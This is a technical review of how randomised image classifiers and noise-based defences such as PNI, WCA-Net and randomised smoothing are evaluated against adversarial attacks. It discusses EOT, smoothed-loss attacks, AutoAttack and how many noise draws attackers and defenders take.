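Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that adapting σ to each image is sound if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed network, with its own fixed noise, selects σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for each image. Because this network is smoothed, its choice of σ has a certified radius within which it can't change. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's, and the two error probabilities add up.

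Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the program classifies correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. Sun and colleagues report these figures for CIFAR-10. In the fixed-noise rows, a diffusion model removes most of the noise before the image goes to an ordinary classifier. The other adaptive method, from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), combines several smoothed classifiers and lets each one abstain.

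| Noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed, 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Multi-scale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Dual | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

(The zeros follow from the limit of 3.2σ, since the program used 10,000 draws.)

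The dual method does better than the multi-scale one at every radius here except zero, and unlike the two smaller fixed levels, it certifies some images at radius 1.75. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the dual method at the first four radii, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for the dual method and not for the fixed levels. The ordering is the same on ImageNet, where a fixed σ of 0.5 leads the dual method at every radius up to 1.5. At radius 1.0, for example, certified accuracy is 52.4% with the fixed level and 48.0% with the dual method. At radius 2.0, however, the dual method certifies 17.0% of images and the fixed level certifies none.

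The learned noise level therefore lets one classifier cover a wider range of radii, but it scores a few points lower where a well-chosen fixed level already works. It also takes about 60% longer than standard smoothing, at 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1 on a single graphics card.

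## Four trained-noise defences re-tested with a smoothed loss

Randomised smoothing uses noisy copies of an image to prove robustness, but an attacker can also average the loss over these copies to work out which way it rises. Eustratiadis et al. did this in 2022 to re-test PNI, Learn2Perturb, SE-SNN and WCA-Net, and their main attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 12.5% and 37.6%. The same four researchers had proposed WCA-Net, and two of them had helped to design SE-SNN, so they had no obvious reason to make these defences look bad.

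### What averaging over draws leaves out

EOT gives the attacker an accurate slope only at the current image. PGD then moves each colour value by a fixed amount. If the loss surface has small bumps, the slope at the start of the move can be a poor guide to the loss at the end.

Suppose that the expected loss at a distance d from the original image, in some direction, is

$$F(d) = 10d + 0.05\sin(1000d)$$

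Between d = 0 and the usual limit of 0.031, the loss rises by about 0.3. The ripples never change the loss by more than 0.05, but they largely determine its slope, which ranges from −40 to +60 and is negative at about 44% of distances. Even an attacker who knew the slope exactly from unlimited draws would often move the wrong way.

Averaging over nearby points removes the ripples. If η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

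$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[F(d+\eta)] = 10d + 0.05\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\sin(1000d)$$

With σ = 0.003, the ripples shrink to about 1% of their original height. The slope stays between 9.4 and 10.6, so every step goes in the right direction.

This kind of averaging is called the Weierstrass transform. At each step, the attack makes m noisy copies of the current image, computes the gradient for each copy on n draws of the defence's noise, and follows the average:

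$$\omega = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta_i,\, y;\, z_{ij}), \qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here ηᵢ is the noise that the attacker adds to copy i, and z is the defence's own noise. The rest is ordinary PGD. The copies may lie outside the perturbation limit, because the attacker uses them only to compute a gradient. Eustratiadis et al. set m and n to 16, the step size to 0.01 and σ to 0.05. A much smaller σ leaves all the copies on the same bump of the loss surface, and a much larger one makes them too different from the image to give a useful gradient.

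Eustratiadis et al. plot the loss around one CIFAR-10 image as part of their evidence that trained noise makes the loss surface bumpy. The plots look jagged for all four defences, but they are hard to interpret and are weaker evidence than the attack results. A random network gives a different loss each time it classifies the same image, so even a smooth expected loss looks jagged unless each plotted value averages many draws. Eustratiadis et al. don't mention averaging.

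### Results on CIFAR-10

All the networks are ResNet-18s, and the limit is 8/255.

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 47.2% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 13.9% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| WCA-Net | 61.7% | 58.6% | 53.3% | 37.6% |

The defences seem to have had different weaknesses. Learn2Perturb lost 35.6 points when the attack went from 10 steps to 100, and smoothing the loss then removed only another 2.3. SE-SNN followed the same pattern. The earlier scores of both were high mainly because the attack had stopped too soon. WCA-Net lost only 3.1 points to the 90 extra steps, but another 21.0 to smoothing. PNI lost about 18 points to the extra steps and about 18 more to smoothing.

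WCA-Net still has the highest accuracy, at 37.6%, but this is well below the 50% that its noise could produce without any real robustness. The smoothed attack reduced accuracy more than the black-box Square attack, which had left the original WCA-Net with 49.0%. Plain PGD had not been stronger than Square, even with 100 steps.

Smoothing also strengthened other attacks. Adding it to VMI-FGSM, a more elaborate iterative attack, lowered WCA-Net's accuracy from 55.7% to 34.8%, slightly below the result in the table. Even with smoothing, ZOO remained much weaker, leaving the four defences with between 44.3% and 64.8% accuracy.

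### What each kind of averaging contributes

Eustratiadis et al. then ran the ten-step attack with each kind of averaging on its own:

| Averaging at each step | PNI | Learn2Perturb | SE-SNN | WCA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| 16 draws | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| 16 nearby images | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| Both | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

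Either kind alone barely affects PNI, but the two together remove almost 16 points. A simple model of the error in the gradient can account for this. Suppose the gradient varies from one nearby image to the next with variance V_η, and from one draw to the next with variance V_z. If all the nearby images share the same draws, the error in the average has a variance of about

$$\frac{V_\eta}{m} + \frac{V_z}{n}$$

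When both variances are 1, the total variance without averaging is 2. Averaging over only 16 noise draws or only 16 nearby images reduces it to 1.06, because each leaves the other source of error unchanged. Averaging over both reduces it to 0.125. PNI's code uses one set of noisy weights for a whole batch, so the nearby images may well have shared their draws.

But the comparison is unequal, because the combined attack computes 256 gradients per step, while each method alone computes 16. Eustratiadis et al. also tried up to 32 samples of each kind, and 32 of one kind did worse than the combination, but that is still only an eighth of 256. Jeddi and colleagues had barely lowered PNI's accuracy with 80 noise draws per step, which suggests that more draws alone would not have closed the gap, though their attack was shorter and their network was different. There is no similar check for nearby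 images alone.

The combined attack may not be the best use of 256 gradients. If the attacker used 256 nearby images, each with its own draw, both errors would shrink, and the variance in the example would be 2/256, or about 0.008. That is a sixteenth of the variance with 16 images sharing 16 draws, which takes the same number of gradients.

The WCA-Net column also gives reason to doubt the original test of that design. The attack with 16 draws reduced accuracy to 58.4%, whereas Eustratiadis and colleagues had reported 71.4% with 50 draws. The most likely reason is the size of the attack's ten steps, which was 0.8/255 in the original test and about 2.6/255 in the re-test. With larger steps, the attack can make up for a step in the wrong direction.

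### Why the figures may be too low or too high

Eustratiadis et al. retrained all the random networks and warn that their scores may differ from the published ones. They don't report clean accuracy, which would have shown whether the retraining went well. They also describe all four designs as having a term that stops the noise from shrinking, but PNI has no such term, so their version of PNI may differ slightly from the original.

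Some of the ten-step scores may not come from the retrained networks. The 49.4% for PNI and 56.1% for Learn2Perturb match, to the last digit shown, the seven-step results that Jeddi and colleagues had already published. Two retrained networks would be unlikely to reproduce both, and the ablation gives 50.6% and 58.9% for plain ten-step PGD. This makes little difference to the conclusions, because accuracy falls by a large amount between 10 and 100 steps whichever ten-step scores are used.

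PNI's fall to 31.4% at 100 steps is harder to reconcile with the original test by Rakin and colleagues, in which accuracy had levelled off by 40 steps. One possible explanation is that the re-test's "plain" PGD already averaged over draws. The ten-step scores for SE-SNN and WCA-Net, 39.8% and 61.7%, are closer to the ablation's results with 16 draws than to those without averaging. A one-draw attack can stall early where an averaged one keeps improving, so both curves could be right. The other possibility is that the retrained PNI was simply less robust. (The name "PGD100" adds to the confusion. It means 100 steps here, but in the WCA-Net paper, where PGD took ten steps throughout, it appears to mean 100 restarts.)

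The lowest scores look surprisingly low for adversarially trained networks. Eustratiadis et al. don't include such a network without noise, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. PNI's 13.7% and Learn2Perturb's 18.2% are 25 to 30 points lower. Training with noise seems to weaken the underlying network, but the EOT tests by Popovic and colleagues put PNI only 1.1 to 8.3 points below the same network without noise. In both re-tests the gain disappears, but I trust the smaller estimate of the harm more because it comes from a direct comparison.

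Other results suggest that the smoothed attack is still too weak. Eustratiadis et al. also tried it on k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), a defence without randomness that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The attack left it with 30.7% accuracy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already reduced an adversarially trained k-WTA network to 0.16% accuracy. They also smoothed the loss, but used 20,000 random perturbations per step instead of 16.

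The number of samples may not be the whole difference. A small change to the image can switch a k-WTA network to another set of activations, which makes the loss jump. Gradients measure the slope between jumps and miss the jumps themselves, so averaging any number of them can miss the main trend. An attacker can avoid this by using values of the loss:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[L(x+\eta)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\eta\,L(x+\eta)\big]$$

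The right-hand side needs no gradient and includes the effect of every jump. Tramèr and colleagues say their method estimates slopes from differences in the loss, but their printed formula averages gradients. PNI and the other three defences have no such jumps for any fixed draw of the noise, so the k-WTA result may overstate how much the attack misses on these four.

The CIFAR-100 results give another reason for doubt. The smoothed 100-step attack left all four defences with 11% accuracy or less on a ResNet-18, but on a Wide ResNet it left PNI with 31.3% and WCA-Net with 44.5%. The best network on the CIFAR-100 list in *AutoAttack*, Croce and Hein's (2020) code repository, had 36.9% accuracy under attack, and it used extra training data. It is hard to believe that WCA-Net, which trains only on clean images, beat the best adversarially trained network of the time by almost 8 points, so the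 attack probably failed on many images.

### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. They also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each fool 40 of 100 images and 20 of those are the same, together they fool 60, so the accuracy is 40% rather than the 60% measured against each attack alone. Eustratiadis et al. report each attack separately, so even their lowest accuracies could fall if they combined the attacks this way.

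By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without checking how the new defence differed. EOT became a routine check of this kind for random defences.

One of the thirteen defences shows why EOT can fail. It tries to detect attacked images by adding noise to each image and measuring how much the class scores change, on the theory that adversarial examples are fragile. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255, and they had tested it against PGD with EOT. This attack makes the wrong answer stable under noise, but PGD also drives the network's confidence abnormally high, which the same detector can detect.

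Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective so that it altered an image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The network then gave the wrong class a typical level of confidence, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they added EOT to this new objective, the detector caught none. The earlier attack was right to use EOT, but it averaged the gradient of the wrong objective.

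Their general advice is to keep the attack simple, include the whole defence where possible, and find the one or two parts the defence depends on most. The loss should be easy to optimise, and a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack. If gradients don't work, the attacker should try another method, with enough steps and restarts. They also warn that if a defence includes adversarial training with a weak attack, it can be less robust than adversarial training alone, as PNI was on ImageNet.

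For WCA-Net, this advice suggests attacking the scores without the noise, since all of the noise enters just before the last layer. It also suggests changing the loss. If WCA-Net's scores are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, smoothing won't help, because an average of zeros is still zero. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

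Here z_y is the true class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged. Croce and Hein introduced it for AutoAttack.

### Standard tools for random defences

AutoAttack normally runs four attacks: PGD with automatic step sizes on two losses, the Square attack, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. Its mode for random defences runs only the two versions of PGD, with 20 draws per step and no restarts. FAB is unsuitable here because it stops at the decision boundary, as the C&W attack did against Learn2Perturb.

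Croce and Hein tested a similar procedure on random defences from three papers, none of them among the four here. It lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests, by between 5.9 and 37.7 points. They kept Square and made it average 20 classifications before accepting a change. Square was still weak, leaving 78.6% accuracy on one defence, while PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 48.8%.

The random mode would be a useful minimum test for trained noise, but it doesn't average over nearby images, so it could miss most of what the smoothed attack found in WCA-Net. It also leaves out Square, which removes the black-box comparison that first exposed WCA-Net's problem.

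Another gap, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*, is that the program classifies each attacked image only once to decide whether the attack worked. Suppose the first attack produces an image that the network gets wrong on 20% of draws. One time in five, the program records a success and doesn't try the second attack, which might have fooled the network on every draw. Their version classifies each candidate 20 times and keeps the one the network classifies least accurately. They report that this raises the attack success rate by up to 10 percentage points against defences that clean the image with a diffusion model.

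*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) compares AutoAttack with other attacks on networks that randomly transform each image. With ten draws per step, the standard version of AutoAttack was much less effective than ordinary PGD with EOT, and an attack built for the defence was more effective still. A good score under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a random network is robust, even though AutoAttack is among the best tests for deterministic networks.

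The leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) excludes random defences by requiring a network to give the same output every time for the same image. Its maintainers acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness, but argue that EOT isn't always enough and that robust accuracy means something different when the output can change between runs. They say they will lift the rule if someone develops a reliable standard test. Until then, PNI or WCA-Net could enter only with the noise switched off or fixed.

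The maintainers also added an automatic warning to AutoAttack, which appears when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks. They chose this rule after testing on k-WTA, where AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.5% and 30 restarts of Square reduced it to 7.4%. In the original tests of WCA-Net, Square lowered accuracy by about 22 points more than PGD did, which is more than a hundred times the threshold.

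*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares three published random defences, including randomised smoothing, with deterministic versions. The two versions of each defence were similarly robust to PGD, so the protection came from some other part of the design. None of the three defences learns its noise scale, but the same comparison would work for trained noise.

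### Automated attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by having agents try to break published defences against adversarial examples, using the original research code. Agents here are programs in which a large language model writes and runs code on its own.

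One agent broke 75% of a set of simplified defences written as exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. A second agent, with a stronger language model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Success on simplified examples is therefore a poor predictor of success on research code. These figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, because language models have improved a great deal since then.

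A successful attack by an agent would show conclusively that a defence can be broken, because anyone can check the attacked images on new draws of the noise, but a failed attempt would be weak evidence that the defence works, as with any other attack. PNI, Learn2Perturb, SE-SNN and WCA-Net would be good targets because their weaknesses are already partly known, but nobody seems to have published an automated re-test of them.

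## How many draws the attacker and the defender take

The robustness of a random network depends on how many draws go into each prediction and how often the attacker may try. Let p be the probability that the network classifies a given attacked image correctly on a single new draw. Testers can turn p into a score in three ways:

- Average accuracy is the mean of p over all test images. This is the usual robust accuracy for defences that classify with one draw.
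- Vote accuracy is the share of images for which the true class wins a vote over many draws. With two classes, the vote is usually right if p is above one half and usually wrong if it is below.
- Survival over k tries is the mean of pᵏ, the chance that the network is right every time when an attacker submits the same image k times.

These scores can differ widely. If a network misclassifies an image on 10% of draws, an attacker has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of fooling it at least once in ten independent tries, and a 90% chance in 22. The table compares three imaginary two-class networks with the same average accuracy.

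| Network | Average accuracy | Vote of 101 draws | Survival over 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 60% of images, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Right on 60% of draws for every image | 60% | 98% | 0.6% |
| Always right on a third of images, right on 40% of draws for the rest | 60% | 35% | 33% |

### When choosing at random helps

Suppose a defence has two classifiers, A and B. For a certain image, one perturbation fools A, another fools B, and none fools both. Each classifier alone has 0% robust accuracy on this image. If the defence picks one of them at random after the attacker has chosen a perturbation, average accuracy is 50%, and no stronger attack can reduce it. But an attacker who may submit the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability 99.9%.

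For a random choice among classifiers with probabilities qᵢ, accuracy on one image under the best possible attack is

$$1-\max_{\delta}\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf 1\{\delta \text{ fools classifier } i\}$$

Choosing a classifier at random helps only to the extent that the classifiers have different weak points. If one perturbation fools all of them, the random choice achieves nothing.

A defence can sometimes use the differences between classifiers better without randomness. If no perturbation fools more than one of three classifiers, a classifier picked at random is right at least two thirds of the time. A majority vote is always right, so the attacker gains nothing by trying again.

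Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a game. The attacker incurs a small penalty for each image it changes, or for how far it moves the image. They prove that, with this penalty, no pair of deterministic strategies is stable. The best attack moves only images close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. This clears one class's images from the strip beside the boundary, so even a few images of the other class form a majority there. The defender should then relabel the strip as that other class, which makes the old attack a poor one.

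They also show that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. Under an adaptive PGD attack that they ran on CIFAR-10, their mixture had 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Under the C&W attack, the accuracies were 53% and 35%.

The theorem shows that a good mixture exists, but not that Gaussian noise produces one. Pinot and colleagues note that a network with injected noise amounts to an infinite mixture of perturbed classifiers, but their analysis doesn't rely on noise. To produce a good mixture, trained noise would need draws with different weak points, and the training losses of PNI and WCA-Net don't directly reward that.

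An attack's loss has to match the way the defence reaches its answer. Suppose a mixture contains two classifiers, A with margin 1 − t and B with margin 1 + t, where t is the size of the perturbation in some direction and can be anything from −2 to 2. The average margin is 1 everywhere, so an attack on it has no gradient to follow and leaves accuracy at 100%. That figure is correct if the defence averages the two margins before deciding. If the defence instead picks one classifier at random, the correct figure is 50%, because at t = 2 A is wrong and B is right.

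### Why more draws strengthen the attack

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, work out when an attack computed on one set of draws fails on another. They assume that the network averages its scores over the draws used for prediction. If those scores are linear in the image, the distance from the image to the boundary with wrong class c, measured in the direction of the attack, is

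$$r_c=\frac{f_y(x)-f_c(x)}{\|\nabla_x(f_y-f_c)(x)\|_2\;\cos\alpha_c}$$

Here f_y and f_c are the scores of the true class and of class c, and α is the angle between the attack and the direction in which the margin over class c falls fastest. If cos α is zero or negative, the attack never reaches the boundary with class c. The attack fails exactly when it is shorter than r_c for every wrong class c. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, an attack at α = 0 needs a length of 1 to reach the boundary. At α = 60°, the cosine is 0.5 and the attack needs a length of 2.

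For curved scores, Däubener and Fischer add (L/2)‖δ‖ to the denominator, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. This makes the condition sufficient for robustness but not necessary, and very loose. They trained a Bayesian network with extra noise on its inputs to keep L at or below 20. Its scores are probabilities, so a margin can't exceed 1. Even with a gradient of zero, the condition covers attacks only up to a length of 0.32, while their main tests on the same dataset use 1.5. The linear formula matched the measured accuracy well for small attacks, so it is more useful for describing accuracy than for guaranteeing robustness.

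The number of draws enters through the angle. Suppose the gradient averaged over all draws has length 1, and each single draw adds an error of length 3 in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a one-step attack then does roughly this:

| Draws in the attack | Draws in the prediction | Cosine of the angle | Gradient length at prediction | Average fall in margin per unit of attack |
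|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.30 | 3.16 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

Increasing the attacker's draws from 1 to 100 triples the damage. The number of draws the defender takes at prediction doesn't change the average damage, because more draws improve the angle for the attacker but shorten the gradient by the same factor. Däubener and Fischer derive this cancellation in general.

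They also conclude that an attacker can reduce the advantage of randomness but never cancel it, because the prediction is still random and the angle never reaches zero. They are right about the angle, but the table suggests a less favourable conclusion for the defence. With enough draws, the attack lowers the average margin by as much as it would on a deterministic network with the mean gradient. Outcomes still vary around that average, which sometimes saves an image and sometimes loses one.

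The exception is a network whose gradients largely cancel, as they do for A and B, because more draws can't lengthen a short mean gradient. Däubener and Fischer link robustness to a short mean gradient and high gradient variance. In this linear approximation, a short mean gradient weakens even the best attack, while high variance mostly increases the number of draws the attacker needs.

### The experiments

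The experiments used six randomized networks. On Fashion-MNIST, two had learned distributions over their weights: a Bayesian network and an "infinite mixture", which is similar but trains on the likelihood of the averaged prediction. Two more added Gaussian noise to the input. On CIFAR-10, two Wide ResNets used dropout at test time, setting random activations to zero. The attack took one step using a gradient averaged over 100 draws, and the perturbation had an L2 limit of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

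| Network | Clean, 1 draw | Clean, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 87.0% | 88.6% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout, 0.3 | 92.1% | 92.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Dropout, 0.6 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

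(The column headings count draws at prediction.)

Averaging over more draws at prediction changed accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point in five of the six networks. It may still have affected individual images, because averaging pushes each image towards being always right or always wrong, and these shifts can cancel in the total. WCA-Net lost accuracy because the shifts didn't cancel.

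In each pair, the network with the more variable predictions was more robust. The largest gap, 11.5 points, is between the infinite mixture and the Bayesian network. Their mean gradients have nearly the same length (0.50 and 0.52), but the standard deviation of each gradient entry is three times as large in the mixture (0.096 against 0.032).

At least some of that gap probably comes from testing both networks with the same number of draws. Fashion-MNIST images have 784 pixels, so these figures imply that the error in a single draw's gradient is about 5.3 times as long as the mean gradient for the mixture, and 1.7 times as long for the Bayesian network. By the same calculation as in the table of angles, an attack with 100 draws achieves about 88% of the attainable fall in margin on the mixture and 99% on the Bayesian network. Reaching 99% on the mixture would take roughly 1,000 draws. Däubener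 and Fischer warn that different networks may need different numbers of draws.

The attack on the mixture was also weakened because the mixture's probabilities were often so close to 1 that the gradient nearly vanished. The attack became stronger against the mixture, but not against the Bayesian network, when it used averaged raw scores with the C&W loss instead.

The measured variance does not explain the difference in robustness between the two dropout networks, since the standard deviation of the gradient rounds to 0.0000 in both. However, the more robust network has a mean gradient about 16% shorter. PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy more than the single-step attack did, but the same network in each tested pair remained more accurate.

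### Attackers who try again

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* calls the advantage an attacker gains by retrying the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The attacker submits the same image repeatedly and needs to see only the final label. Retrying is useless against a deterministic version of the defence, which resets its random seed before every prediction and so always gives the same answer for the same image.

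The test used randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 noisy copies of each test image divided into votes of different sizes. The random version was less robust than the fixed one at every size, including the standard 100 copies. Larger votes still help a great deal, but images close to a tie remain vulnerable. If each draw is right with probability 0.9, a vote of 101 draws is practically never wrong. If that probability is 0.55, the vote is wrong about 16% of the time, and an attacker who tries ten times has an 82% chance of getting at least one wrong vote.

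*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* suggests that an attacker who needs only one success would use a very different attack from EOT. In principle both attacks have the same target, because if draws are independent, the perturbation that minimises p, the chance that one draw is classified correctly, also minimises pᵏ, the chance that all k draws are. But EOT raises the expected loss, which is only a stand-in for p, so it may produce a perturbation that makes a few draws extremely wrong rather than one that makes more draws slightly wrong.

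Fixing the seed also shows how much of a defence's score depends on randomness. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions had the same accuracy under PGD with about five or more noisy copies. By contrast, DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, had 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two patterns and 88% with three.

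The figures for two and three patterns suggest that the attack was weak. If accuracy is 67% with one fixed pattern, the attacker can fool that pattern on 33% of images. When the defender chooses evenly at random between two patterns, an attacker who fools only one of them still succeeds half the time on those images, which limits accuracy to 83.5%. With three patterns the limit is 89%. The reported scores are within about a point of these limits, so the attack did hardly better than one that targets a single pattern and works only when the defender draws it. Averaging the gradients of two or three known patterns takes little compute and would show how much of the 21 points is due to masking.

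A fixed version is also easier to evaluate, because it allows a brute-force check. The tester picks between one and six directions in the space of images, tries a grid of points within the perturbation limit, and then runs PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid contains adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are misleading.

On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On k-WTA, a defence that keeps only the largest activations, ten restarts found 86% and the grid found 95%. The same check would work on one fixed draw of a PNI or WCA-Net network. Fixing the noise removes randomised smoothing's guarantee, because an attacker who knows the noise can tailor the attack to it.

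### Approximate gradients and a better loss

Averaging gradients over many draws does not help the attacker if each gradient is wrong. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random series of operations, such as blurring, cropping and colour changes, to each image. Some of these operations have no useful gradient, so BaRT's designers trained a small neural network to imitate each operation and took gradients through the imitation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 16/255.

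| Operations used | Clean accuracy | Imitation networks | Operations ignored in the gradient | Exact gradients where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26, some without useful gradients | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| 21, all differentiable | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

The imitations overstated accuracy by 27 and 39 points, and did worse than ignoring the operations. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels less than 11 places away, but cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image moves pixels much further.

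Exact gradients weren't enough either. The paper tuned a new defence of this kind, using only differentiable operations, and it kept 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette under EOT. A stronger attack cut this to 6.3%. That attack averaged the raw scores over draws before computing the loss, gave more weight to gradients through the network's skip connections, and carried over several running averages of earlier gradients from step to step. Without the running averages, it left 51%. With EOT, using the same order of operations for all draws within a step was alone enough to cut accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%, because the gradients then varied less. The gap between the attacks was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where EOT left 33.8% and the stronger attack left 29.9%.

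### A defence that averages shifted copies

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that needs no training. It uses stochastic resonance, a signal-processing technique that recovers fine detail by averaging several perturbed measurements. The defence shifts the image by a few pixels, computes the network's features and shifts them back, then averages the features over all the shifts. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, this takes 49 passes through the network.

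Despite its name, the version Lao and colleagues tested is deterministic. It runs through every shift in the range, so it gives the same answer each time, and all three scores are equal. An attacker needs no draws and can compute the exact gradient through all the passes, as Lao and colleagues did in what they call the worst case. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

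| Attack | No shifts | Shifts, attack ignores them | Shifts, attack includes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 48.2% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| PGD-100 | 46.4% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
| C&W | 47.4% | 55.5% | 52.7% |
| AutoAttack | 44.1% | 49.8% | – |

The attack was adaptive in the basic sense, and under PGD-100 it removed 2.8 of the 8.8 points gained. But AutoAttack left accuracy at 49.8%, lower than any of the adaptive attacks did, even without taking the shifts into account. The most important missing result is therefore AutoAttack run through all the shifts, which the standard version could do because the defence is deterministic.

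High accuracy in a non-adaptive test can be very weak evidence of robustness. For MLP-Mixer, a different architecture, shifts raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under non-adaptive PGD at 8/255 from 0.03% to 65.4%, which is higher than the accuracy of any adversarially trained network in the table.

In theory, a perturbation affects each shifted copy differently, so averaging N copies reduces its effect. If the effects are uncorrelated, the average is 1/√N of the original effect, or 14% for 49 copies. But under an adaptive attack on an ImageNet transformer, Lao and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 in the last layer. At that correlation, averaging 49 effects of equal size would leave about 61% of the original effect.

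They also count the memory the attack needs as a defensive advantage, since it rises from 346 MB to 10.6 GB for one ImageNet-sized picture. An attacker can avoid most of this increase by computing the averaged features first and then working out the gradient one shift at a time. That takes longer but needs little more memory than a single pass.

### Choosing the number of draws

With a random defence, a tester can keep the rest of the attack fixed and raise the number of draws per step until robust accuracy stops falling. The tester should report the whole curve, because a single score doesn't show whether accuracy was still falling. Däubener and Fischer give a short curve for an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with random weights in its last layer. Accuracy was 48.0% with one draw, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. Accuracy was still falling at ten draws, so 43.9% is only an upper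 bound on robust accuracy, even for that attack.

A flat curve isn't proof of a good attack either. The tuned defence in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* had these accuracies on Imagenette after 200 steps:

| Loss that the attack raises | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the separate losses (EOT) | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Loss of the averaged probabilities | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
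| Margin of the averaged raw scores | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |

A tester with only the top row would have stopped at five draws and reported about 75%. The number of steps matters as much. With ten draws and 50 steps, the three losses gave similar results, between 80.7% and 82.4%. After 800 steps, they gave 71.7%, 65.1% and 58.3%. So the tester needs to repeat the curve with more steps and at least one other loss.

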